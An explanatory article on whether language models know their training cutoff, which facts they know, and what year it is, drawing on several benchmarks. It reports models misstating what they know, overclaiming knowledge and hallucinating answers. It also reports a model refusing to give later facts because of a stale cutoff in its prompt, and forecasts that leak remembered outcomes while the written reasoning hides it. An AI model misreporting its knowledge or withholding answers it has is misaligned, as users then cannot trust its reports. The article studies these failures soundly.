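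When Claude Sonnet 4 gave an answer, it was as accurate about events after February 2023 as about earlier ones, so the entire drop comes from more frequent refusals. The model may have known less about the later events and refused questions it couldn't answer, or it may have known some of the answers and withheld them. The scores alone don't show which. An instruction not to speculate makes withholding more likely, and a multiple-choice test that required an answer could reveal knowledge that this test misses.

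The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 0.77 before September 2023 and 0.28 after. That model kept answering but got most answers wrong, so its drop does reflect missing knowledge.

Refusals can also make a measured cutoff circular. GPT-4o's published, self-reported and measured cutoffs are all October 2023. Its score fell from 0.97 that month to 0.07 in November, and it refused 99% of the questions about events after the drop. Its knowledge may have ended there, or OpenAI may have trained it to decline questions about anything later than its published date. If OpenAI did, the benchmark would have measured the trained refusals and missed any later knowledge, and the matching dates would not show that the model knows its own cutoff. Grok 4's result is clearer because it gave October 2023 as its cutoff but went on answering questions about 2024 correctly, and began refusing most questions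 only around the end of that year.

Errors in the other direction, where a model gets credit for events after its cutoff, are smaller. A model can guess correctly when a question has only two possible answers, such as which of two tennis players won a semi-final. The grader can also be too generous. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might reply that he is alive, which was true when its training data ended, and the grader might accept it. To estimate the effect, the researchers looked at how PLLuM, a Polish model, answered 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got full marks on 7.9% of them and partial marks on 10.7%, for an average of about 0.27. Mistral Small 3.2, the model PLLuM was built from, attempted only 15 answers about events from 2025 and got all of them wrong. A model that often guesses can therefore score 0.2 or 0.3 on events after its cutoff, but this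 has little effect on the date at which its scores drop.

Measured cutoffs are probably accurate to within a month or two. The drop for gpt-oss-20b was in July 2023 in the paper but in September on the leaderboard, while the drop for gpt-oss-120b moved from September to August. The measured cutoffs also reflect knowledge of English-language news, and about 65% of the questions come from British outlets. The dates could well differ for a model that learned more from other languages. The Lodz researchers plan national versions of the test, beginning with Poland.

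### Newer models on the leaderboard

By August 2026 the leaderboard included several models that were not in the paper. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped sharply near its published cutoff, as people might expect. It scored 1.57 for November 2024, 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025, the month of its published cutoff. GPT-5's score fell more gradually, from 1.46 for June 2024 to about 0.9 for July and August, 0.51 for September, the month of its published cutoff, and close to zero by December.

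Claude Opus 4.5 has the longest tail. Its training data runs to August 2025, and the marketing guide gives its reliable knowledge cutoff as May 2025. But PELT put its last drop in January 2025, seven months before the data ends:

| Month of the events | Claude Opus 4.5's average score |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.50 |
| January 2025 | 1.09 |
| February 2025 | 0.62 |
| March 2025 | 0.21 |
| April 2025 | 0.46 |
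| May 2025 | 0.14 |
| June 2025 | 0.00 |

This looks like the effect of delayed coverage, which leaves less training text about the most recent months, in a model trained on far more data than the small ones researchers can examine in detail. Refusals may again explain part of it, because the leaderboard's monthly figures do not separate them from wrong answers. Either way, a user who asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the news of May 2025, the last month of its reliable period, would seldom have got a correct answer.

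The leaderboard leaves the self-reported cutoff blank for all of these additions, so it cannot show whether newer models state their cutoffs more accurately. Its questions also stop in October 2025, so a model with data to January 2026, such as Claude Fable 5, would reach the last question before its scores fell.

### Dates in the prompt

The simplest way for a model to give the right cutoff date is to read it in its system prompt. OpenAI has confirmed that it appends a sentence with the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system prompt. The confirmation came in a reply on the company's behalf in a thread on its developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, after a user noticed the extra text. According to the reply, without that sentence the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge" and makes more mistakes about the previous year. This is the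 most direct statement by an AI developer on the subject, and it implies that training had not taught GPT-4o mini its own cutoff.

However, GPT-4o mini's stated cutoff in the Lodz researchers' test was October 2021, two years before the published one. OpenAI may have removed the sentence by then, or it may not have affected the model's answer.

OpenAI also put a cutoff date in GPT-5's hidden prompt. A developer quoted the prompt in the thread *TO OPENAI*; it gave the knowledge cutoff as October 2024 and the current date as 15 August 2025. The published cutoff is 30 September 2024, so GPT-5 could give nearly the right date just by repeating its prompt.

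A model may repeat a wrong cutoff from its system prompt. In 2026, a developer named dmarkin reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not "state reliably" any later facts. OpenAI's documentation gives 31 August 2025, 14 months later. Another user replied that the model could give news up to June 2025 without searching the web, and a third reproduced the wrong date. If these accounts are right, GPT-5.4 had at least a year of knowledge beyond its stated cutoff.

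The next model, GPT-5.5, has a published cutoff of 1 December 2025, but in May 2026 users found that it also gave its cutoff as June 2024. In a different interface it gave August 2025. In the thread *Stealth Model Swap?*, one user turned off web search and asked for the latest OpenAI model, and GPT-5.5 named GPT-4o, from May 2024. Another user asked for news of the war in Ukraine and got an account that ended in June 2024. The first user suspected that OpenAI was secretly sending requests to an older model. A reply signed Mark G. listed this as one of three possible explanations, along with an outdated self-reported date and an inconsistency in the documentation, and said that the internal team was looking into it.

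Both wrong dates match the published cutoffs of earlier OpenAI models, August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and June 2024 for GPT-4.1, so somebody may have left an old cutoff date in the hidden prompt. This would also explain the answers about Ukraine, if the model was limiting itself to events before the date in its prompt. But an older model behind the same name would give the same answers, and users could not test which explanation was right by removing the hidden prompt and asking again.

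Llama's perfect record raises the same doubt. The software that runs a chatbot wraps each conversation in a fixed pattern of text called a chat template, and the template for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 includes a line that gives December 2023 as the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B all gave that date. If they had worked it out from their own knowledge, the 8B model should have given an earlier date, because its scores dropped six months earlier than those of the 70B models. The models probably read the date in the template, though Meta may also have taught it to them in post-training. Deleting the line or putting a false date in it would show whether their answers depend on it. *LLMLagBench* reports no such test, so the Llama results don't count as evidence of self-knowledge.

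Other developers have adopted the practice. According to the marketing guide, the chat template for MiniMax M3 contains a cutoff of January 2026, and the prompts Alibaba supplies with recent Qwen models give only a year, 2026.

### Dates learned in training

When the prompt contains no date, a model's stated cutoff has to come from its parameters. The developer may have put it there in post-training. Google's Gemma 3 models may be an example. The 4B and 27B versions both gave 9 November 2023 as their cutoff, although their measured cutoffs are four months apart. Two models of different sizes could hardly have reached the same day by judging where their knowledge fades, so they must have learned the date from text. It isn't clear which text, because the date doesn't match the August 2024 cutoff that Google published for both.

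According to the marketing guide, the maintainers of Alibaba's Qwen models say that self-reported cutoffs are unreliable because nobody trains the models to identify themselves. The guide leaves self-reported dates out of its tables wherever a better source existed.

A 2026 experiment in *to what extent is qwen3 32b predicting its persona* comes closest to a controlled test. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents that said Qwen3's cutoff is October 2024 and explained what a cutoff is. The documents also contained many true facts from 2025, such as Mark Carney's election victory in Canada. The researchers then asked the model about those facts to see whether it would decline to answer on the grounds that they came after its cutoff.

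| System prompt | Refusals because of the cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "You are Claude" | 2% |
| "You are Qwen3" | 5% |
| Long Qwen3 prompt | 6% |
| Instruction to roleplay as Qwen3 | 17% |

Before this training, when the model did not yet know the facts, it refused between 36% and 56% of the time. Documents about a model's cutoff can therefore make it behave as though it had that cutoff, but the effect is weak, and the model mostly just answers if it knows the facts. The long prompt is a less clean test than the short one because it included its own cutoff, January 2025. The experiment counted refusals and did not include a question about the model's cutoff, so it supports the idea that models can learn cutoff dates from documents but does not show that they repeat those dates.

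### Dates absorbed from older chatbots

A model can also learn a cutoff date that no developer meant to teach it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model whose published cutoff was September 2021. People posted their conversations with it all over the web, including many replies that mentioned that date, and later models trained on those pages. A model trained on many examples of "My knowledge cutoff is" followed by "September 2021" would tend to give that date as its own.

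The dates in *LLMLagBench* fit this account. The stated cutoff is September 2021 for OpenChat 3.5, both gpt-oss models and, on one occasion, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It is October 2023, the published cutoff of GPT-4o, for Grok 3, Grok 4, Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral's Ministral 8B. The measured cutoffs of those five models range from January 2023 to January 2025, so they are unlikely to have all arrived at the same month by examining their own knowledge.

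A rough calculation suggests that this is more than chance. The benchmark includes 30 models from developers other than OpenAI, and all the self-reported dates fall within a span of 52 months. If those 30 models had spread their answers evenly over the span, the number to land on September 2021 or October 2023 would be about

$$30 \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 1.2$$

and in fact seven did. The calculation is generous, because Grok 3 and Grok 4 are closely related and because real cutoffs bunch together too. Some of the copying may also have happened in post-training, if developers used another chatbot's answers as examples.

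If models learn their stated cutoffs from training text, that would explain why nearly all the wrong dates are too early, since the only cutoffs in that text are those of older models. A date left over from an earlier model's prompt would usually be too early for the same reason.

Still, the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has traced one of these answers to particular pages in the training data, or trained models with and without old chatbot conversations and compared the dates they give. A user in the forum thread *GPT-4 Turbo Knowledge cutoff Issues* reported that adding "GPT-3" or "GPT-4" to a prompt could switch the stated year between 2020 and 2021. We would expect this from a model that completes a familiar sentence about a named chatbot, but the trial was informal, with a few screenshots.

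### Dates guessed from thin coverage

The remaining explanation is that a model gives as its cutoff the date when its knowledge becomes thin. If so, its accuracy should start to fall around that date, but this does not happen for the models with the largest errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022, yet it averaged 1.46 on events from 2023, slightly below its 1.68 for 2022. Grok 4's scores are level through October 2023, and those of gpt-oss-120b are level through September 2021. These models could correctly describe events from a year or more after the cutoffs they gave.

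Claude Sonnet 4 fits better. It gave April 2024 as its cutoff, and its score for that month was 0.54, the lowest before its final drop. The scores rose back above 1 by August, so a model that took the first sparse stretch of data as the end could have placed its cutoff too early. One match among so many models may well be a coincidence. A better test would be to ask a model that had only been pre-trained, on data without statements by other chatbots, when its text ends.

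## Whether a model can tell which facts it knows

A model that cannot report its training cutoff might still recognise which facts it knows. For most users this would be more useful than a date, because even a correct cutoff does not show whether the model learned a particular fact from the year before the cutoff.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied how well models judge whether their own answers are correct. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) reached a much less favourable result for dated financial facts. The later paper addresses a problem for investors, who test a trading model by having it predict past prices. The test means little if the model already knows what happened, so one safeguard is to ask the model which outcomes it knows.

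### Four questions about each fact

Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 US facts dated from 1999 to 2026. These are 1,353 monthly figures from twelve economic series such as inflation and unemployment, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly interest-rate outcomes from the US Federal Reserve. The researchers scored answers against the first published value because agencies often revise their figures later.

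Each fact yields four multiple-choice questions. For US consumer price inflation in June 2023, the possible values are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the right one is 3.0%.

| Question | What the model has to do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Give inflation for June 2023 | The four values |
| Recall | Recall the figure from memory | Each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a best guess |
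| Predict | Predict inflation for June 2023, with no date given for today | Each value twice, once as a known outcome and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | Make the same prediction as if today were 31 May 2023 | The same as for Predict |

The model receives each question separately, with the options shuffled, and replies with one letter. In every question except the first, the model uses that letter both to pick a value and to make a claim about what it knows.

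A model could do well on such questions without knowing the answers, because many of the figures barely change from month to month. Repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those facts out of the accuracy score. The June 2023 question stays in because inflation in May was 4.0%, and the option closest to that, 3.4%, is wrong.

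The Federal Reserve's decisions needed a different control, since it left its rate unchanged in 78% of months. The researchers averaged a model's accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so that always answering "unchanged" scores only a third. The score then covers 1,007 numerical facts with four options and 333 rate decisions with three, and random guessing would get

$$\frac{1007 \times \frac{1}{4} + 333 \times \frac{1}{3}}{1340} \approx 0.27$$

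### How much models claim to know

GPT-5 answered 76% of these 1,340 controlled facts correctly, but in the Recall question it claimed to know only about 45% of them. The 45% is calculated from Qian and colleagues' report that GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the 1,109 facts dated up to the end of its knowledge and all 231 later ones. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%.

Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is a = k + 0.27(1 − k), which gives

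$$k = \frac{a - 0.27}{0.73}$$

The table applies this correction to all six of the general-purpose models in the study.

| Model | Correct answers | Share known, after removing lucky guesses | Claimed, controlled facts | Claimed, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 31% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 48% |
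| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | Not reported | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | Not reported | 71% |

After the correction, GPT-5 still claims to know much less than it does. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 also claim less than they know in the uncorrected figures, but about as much as they know in the corrected ones. Llama-3.3-70B claims more than twice as much as it knows, and the two small Qwen models claim to know roughly 70% of the facts, with accuracy not far above chance.

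The correction is rough because it treats a model as either knowing a fact or guessing blindly. A model that remembers only that inflation was about 3% in mid-2023 can still rule out one or two of the answer options.

### Whether they claim the right facts

A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. To check for this, Qian and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on the facts it claimed to know with its accuracy on those it said it did not know.

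| Model | Accuracy on claimed facts | Accuracy on disclaimed facts | Difference among facts of similar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 61% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 48% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 34% | 39 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 29% | 28 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 31% | 6 points |

The last column matters because a model's claims could look informative just because it denies knowing anything recent. This accounts for about half of GPT-5's difference. The remaining difference is clearly above zero for every model except Qwen3-8B, so those models' claims carry some information about individual facts. GPT-4o's claims carry the most. DeepSeek-V3.2 claims to know roughly the right number of facts, but it is only slightly more likely to be able to answer those than the others.

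That is not enough to protect a test of a trading model. If an investor kept only the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know, GPT-5 would still answer 75% of those from before its knowledge ends, compared with 33% of later ones. In one case, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

It is less clear that GPT-5 misjudges its own knowledge. "I know this value" doesn't specify how confident a model must be, and a model may apply a strict standard. For example, a model might claim to know a fact only when it estimates that its answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Even if its estimates were accurate, it could easily be right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't know, as GPT-5 was.

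Asking the model for a probability would distinguish between the two possibilities. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. Qian and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, and they note that stated probabilities might behave differently from the multiple-choice claims they studied. But a strict standard cannot explain why models claim to know facts they get wrong. Llama-3.3-70B was wrong on 42% of the facts it claimed to know, and the Qwen models on about 60%.

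The claims also depend a lot on the kind of fact. GPT-5 got 59% of the share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them, and GPT-4o got 33% right but claimed to know none. For Federal Reserve decisions, claims and accuracy were much closer. These models may have learned that a chatbot shouldn't claim to remember share prices, and so deny knowing them even when they do. The comparison among facts of similar date mixes different kinds of fact, so some of the remaining difference could come from this habit.

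### Recognising a value and recalling it

Multiple choice has an advantage over the open questions in *LLMLagBench*, the news-based test, because a model has to answer, so refusals can't mask its knowledge. But it tests whether a model can recognise a value, which is easier than producing it.

The options in FinDendro are roughly one typical monthly change apart, so a model with only a rough memory of Intel's share price in early 2021 could correctly pick $55.51. "I do not know this value" would still be a fair answer about the exact price.

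A model can also infer an answer it doesn't know. Consumer prices jumped in June 2022, so a model that knew this could have expected the 12-month inflation rate to fall a year later, when that month's increase dropped out of the comparison. The control for repeated values rules out only the simplest of these strategies. GPT-5 scored 33% on facts from after its knowledge ends, which suggests that inference adds a few points above chance, far too little to explain the 75%.

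The distinction hardly matters to the investor, because even a vague memory of a price spoils the test. It matters more to someone who asks a chatbot an open question, because a model that picks 3.0% from four options might give a different figure without them. Nobody has asked these models about the FinDendro facts in open questions.

### Answering when it would be better to abstain

In FinDendro, a model can disclaim a fact and still give a value. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the model must either answer or abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, medicine and software. The model has no web search, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident.

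The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get fully right:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, tied for the best score by answering 39% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions incorrectly.

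GPT-5 disclaimed more than half of the financial facts in FinDendro but rarely abstained in AA-Omniscience, probably largely because the formats differ. It gives a value in either case, but in FinDendro it can label that value as a guess, while admitting ignorance in AA-Omniscience means giving no answer.

Jackson and colleagues also calculate an overall score that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and leaves abstentions at zero. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering gains it on average

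$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

points, so it should answer only when q is above one half. GPT-5's figures give a total of about −10 on a scale from −100 to 100, and it would have done better by abstaining from every question. Claude 4.1 Opus knew slightly less, with 36% correct, but had the highest score, 4.8, because it guessed less often.

The rate varies widely among newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by 4 points. By November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, the latest OpenAI models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The increase from 51% may not be real, because the September figures may come from an earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence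 Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version.

At the other extreme, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon also ranked first on AA-Omniscience as a whole in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so it did not achieve its low rate by knowing little and abstaining from nearly everything. A model can therefore know a lot without guessing frequently.

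A model can have a high rate and still make few errors, because the calculation leaves out every question it gets right. A model that answers 75% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% would be wrong on about 15% of all questions. A low rate does not prove good self-knowledge either, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

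The measure also cannot detect answers that a model knew but withheld, which is the error GPT-5 appears to make in FinDendro. It shows little about recent events either, because fewer than 2% of the questions in the original version first became answerable in 2025, the year the test came out.

### Where knowledge and claims end

Because its facts have dates, FinDendro can also show whether a model stops claiming knowledge at the point where its knowledge stops. For each model, the researchers took the accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, B, and set a threshold halfway between that level and chance, C:

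$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

The end of a model's knowledge is the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold, T. For a model with 55% accuracy in 2015–2020, T is 41%. The end of its claimed knowledge is the last quarter in which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it did in 2015–2020.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Published cutoff |
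|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's claims to know facts end in the same quarter as its actual knowledge, which is also the quarter of its published cutoff, and it disclaimed every controlled fact from later quarters. Trained refusals might explain such a match in the news-based test, but they cannot here, because GPT-5 had to pick a value and its accuracy also fell. So GPT-5 appears to recognise quite accurately which period it has no knowledge of, even though it disclaims many earlier facts that it can answer questions about.

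Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy dropped. With a lower threshold, set a third of the way up from chance, the gap is still six or seven quarters. GPT-4o's gap is less certain, because the same change increases it from one quarter to six.

### Why Llama's knowledge seems to end in 2021

The news-based test found the last drop in Llama-3.3-70B's scores in September 2023, more than two years after the second quarter of 2021. Nobody has tested why the dates differ, but the most likely reason is that the tests use different kinds of facts. The news questions cover widely reported stories, whereas a monthly exchange rate or a share price to the cent may appear on only a few pages, and knowledge of rarely mentioned facts declines earlier. GPT-4o shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Its financial knowledge ends in early 2023 and its news knowledge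 in October.

The choice of questions could also move the date. Qian and colleagues sampled economic figures and share prices more densely from 2021 on, so Federal Reserve rate decisions make up 25% of the facts before 2021 and only 6% from then on. Llama-3.3-70B got 32% of the economic figures right, compared with 43% overall, so it must have done better on the other facts, probably on the rate decisions. If so, its measured accuracy would fall in 2021 just because the mix of questions changed. Qian and colleagues mention no correction for this.

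A third test gives an even later date. For each month, *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models 20 times which way the stock market went. It placed the cutoff at the last month for which a model gave an outcome more than 10% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model, this was December 2023, which matches the published cutoff.

This measure counts how often a model offers an outcome, so it is closer to a measure of claimed knowledge than of accuracy. Jia used accuracy only to check that a model did better than chance over its whole period, and Llama 3.1 70B was right for 68% of the months. The model may also have taken the December 2023 date from its chat template. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B offered an outcome 95% of the time but was right for half of the months, which resembles the small Qwen models' confident claims.

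For the 12 models that passed the check, Jia found cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models have published cutoffs. Jia's dates were three to eight months earlier than the published ones for five models, the same for one and a month later for one. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before its published cutoff but a year after the June 2024 cutoff it had given users. This supports the suspicion that the model gave users that date because of an outdated date in its hidden prompt, not because it lacked later knowledge.

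### Telling a model to answer from a past date

If models cannot reliably report which outcomes they know, a tester might tell them to set that knowledge aside. FinDendro's dated prediction question does this for the June 2023 inflation figure by telling the model to assume the date is 31 May 2023. Comparing the answers with those to the undated Predict question isolates the effect of the instruction.

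| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, past date | Accuracy, no date | Accuracy, past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

When told to assume a date before the outcomes were known, GPT-5 almost stopped claiming to know them but got them right just as often. Asked to predict Intel's January 2021 share price as of the end of December 2020, it again denied knowing the price and picked $55.51. This denial is not dishonest in itself, because nobody could have known the outcome on the assumed date. But the instruction had no visible effect on which value GPT-5 picked, so a reader would mistake its memory for forecasting skill.

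The same problem appears in models' probability forecasts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose outcomes they had probably seen in training. The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

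The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose published cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs later, scored 0.136. Their scores were much closer on questions from after both cutoffs.

Reading a model's written reasoning would not have exposed the leak. About 98% of the reasoning did not mention anything after the assumed date, yet the forecasts were still too good. The remaining gap was largest for models trained specifically to reason, even though their reasoning had the fewest mentions of later events.

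Earlier results looked more encouraging. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by instructing them to act as if their training had ended earlier. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on facts such as who is president of the United States, and 70% of the time on the meanings of words such as "TikTok". It worked only 19.2% of the time when an event after the assumed cutoff affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its training ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

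The 82.5% result is compatible with FinDendro. To name the president as of 2022, a model has to pick an older answer that it learned, which it can do even if it also knows the newer one. The June 2023 inflation figure has no older answer to pick. To comply fully, a model would have to forecast the figure without having it in memory, and no instruction can remove it from the model's parameters.

Gao and colleagues also found that reasoning models did far better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. This is compatible with the larger leak that Li and colleagues measured in reasoning models, because the two tasks test different abilities. A model that knows the Olympics took place in 2021 can still work out that someone in 2018 would have expected them in 2020, but it is harder for a model to produce a probability that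 isn't influenced by the real outcome.

A better prompt helps with the easier task. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the assumed cutoff in one short sentence, recall relevant facts from before it in another, and then answer. On indirect questions like the Olympics one, GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 51% to 66%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39% to 59%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its share to 25%, perhaps because this led it to bring up later events.

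Asai and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on 900 historical events since the 13th century, all of which it could date correctly. They gave the model an assumed cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever happened. The correct answer was always "no", and the two added sentences raised the average success rate from 72% to 90%. But a prompt that made the model answer "no" more often, whatever the date, would also have raised the rate. The published results don't rule this out, because they include no assumed cutoffs after the events, where the correct answer would be "yes".

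Naming a past date in a prompt can even lead a model to use hindsight. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, sometimes with the date and sometimes without, and asked them for trading ideas. Jia measured how much more often each model predicted falling markets in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, than in 36 calm months. Adding the true date widened that difference by 22 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 38 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Jia labeled the same data with a date that was wrong by five and a half years, the models' pessimism tended to follow the false date.

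All six of the 2026 models reacted to dates in this way, as did four of the five from 2025. Llama 3.1 70B did not, although it could recall which way the market had gone in most months. A model can therefore have knowledge that does not affect its answers. Knowledge it cannot retrieve on request can also affect its answers once a date appears in the prompt, as with Qwen3.6-27B, which reacted to dates but could name the right year for undated data only 9% of the time.

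## How a model judges what year it is

A developer can teach a model its cutoff in post-training, and the answer stays correct because the cutoff doesn't change, but a current year taught the same way soon goes out of date. Without a date in its prompt or a tool that can read a clock, a model has to estimate the year from training text that ends months before its release.

Even a model that knew its cutoff exactly would usually be wrong if it took the cutoff year to be the current year. Suppose that people use a model evenly from 4 to 16 months after its cutoff, as in the estimate for Claude Fable 5, and that its data runs to the end of month m (1 for January, 12 for December). The share of use that falls in the cutoff year is then

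$$\frac{\max(0,\ 8 - m)}{12}$$

The chance that the cutoff year is still the current year is 58% for a January cutoff, 17% for a June cutoff and zero for a cutoff in August or later. Averaged over all twelve cutoff months, the current year is the cutoff year 19% of the time, the next year 74% and the year after that 7%. A model that has to name a single year should therefore usually name the one after its cutoff year.

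### The year implied by verb tense

A model can write as if it were a certain year without stating the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the implied year and the stated year separately.

For the implied year, they gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there" and looked at the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The *associative current year* is the first year y for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future:

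$$\text{associative year} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

Adding a month to the opening, as in "In 2023 May there", gives a finer estimate. The table shows results for 13 models that had only been pre-trained.

| Model | Pre-training data ends | Year from tense | Month from tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
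| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| Falcon RW 7B | Early 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
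| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The year estimated from tense differs from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method, which matches a model to dated Wikipedia pages. The monthly version of the tense method has an average error of 0.75 years, more than half of which comes from OLMo 2 7B. Without that model, the average error is less than five months.

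Old web pages probably distort this measure less because they rarely mention later years. A stale copy of a Wikipedia page adds old wording about its subject, but a page written in 2015 has little effect on which tense a model uses after "In 2022 there". The measure is still biased towards early years, with estimates too early for eight models and too late for one. This is probably because much of the past-tense writing about a year appears long after it ends.

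The tenses in the training data support this account. OLMo 2 is pre-trained first on a large web collection, then on a smaller, more selective collection. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of both. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the 1B model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the 7B model's from 2022 to 2024. Developers can therefore change the year a model implies through the text they choose for the last part of pre-training.

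The implied year seems to apply more to prompts that give a year than to prompts that name an event. When the prompt named an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events after 2023. But sentences that begin this way usually describe the past, which weakens this evidence.

### The year a model states

The *declarative current year* is the one a model gives when asked. To measure it, van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for pre-trained models and "As of today, what is the year?" for post-trained ones, and averaged the answers. OLMo 2 1B gave these results at different points in its training:

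| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Average stated year | Standard deviation across prompts | Average probability of the stated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pre-training stage | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4% |
| After the second pre-training stage | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6% |
| After the first post-training step | 2023 | 0 | 60% |
| The researchers' own rerun of that step | 2023 | 0 | 48% |
| A rerun without years in the examples | 2021 | 0 | 19% |

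The scattered answers before post-training are unsurprising because the model is only continuing text, and a story that begins "The year is" can take place at any time. The first post-training step, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, makes it treat the same words as a question about the present.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The model still gave the same year whenever a prompt produced one, but that year changed to 2021. So learning to answer questions is enough to produce a consistent year, and the years in the examples help determine which one.

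In the other experiment, they kept all the examples but added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. They trained eight models this way, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. All eight output the shifted year or one within a year of it, and the model with the largest shift gave 2223 as the current year. Since only the numbers differed, this is good evidence that the years in the examples caused the models' answers.

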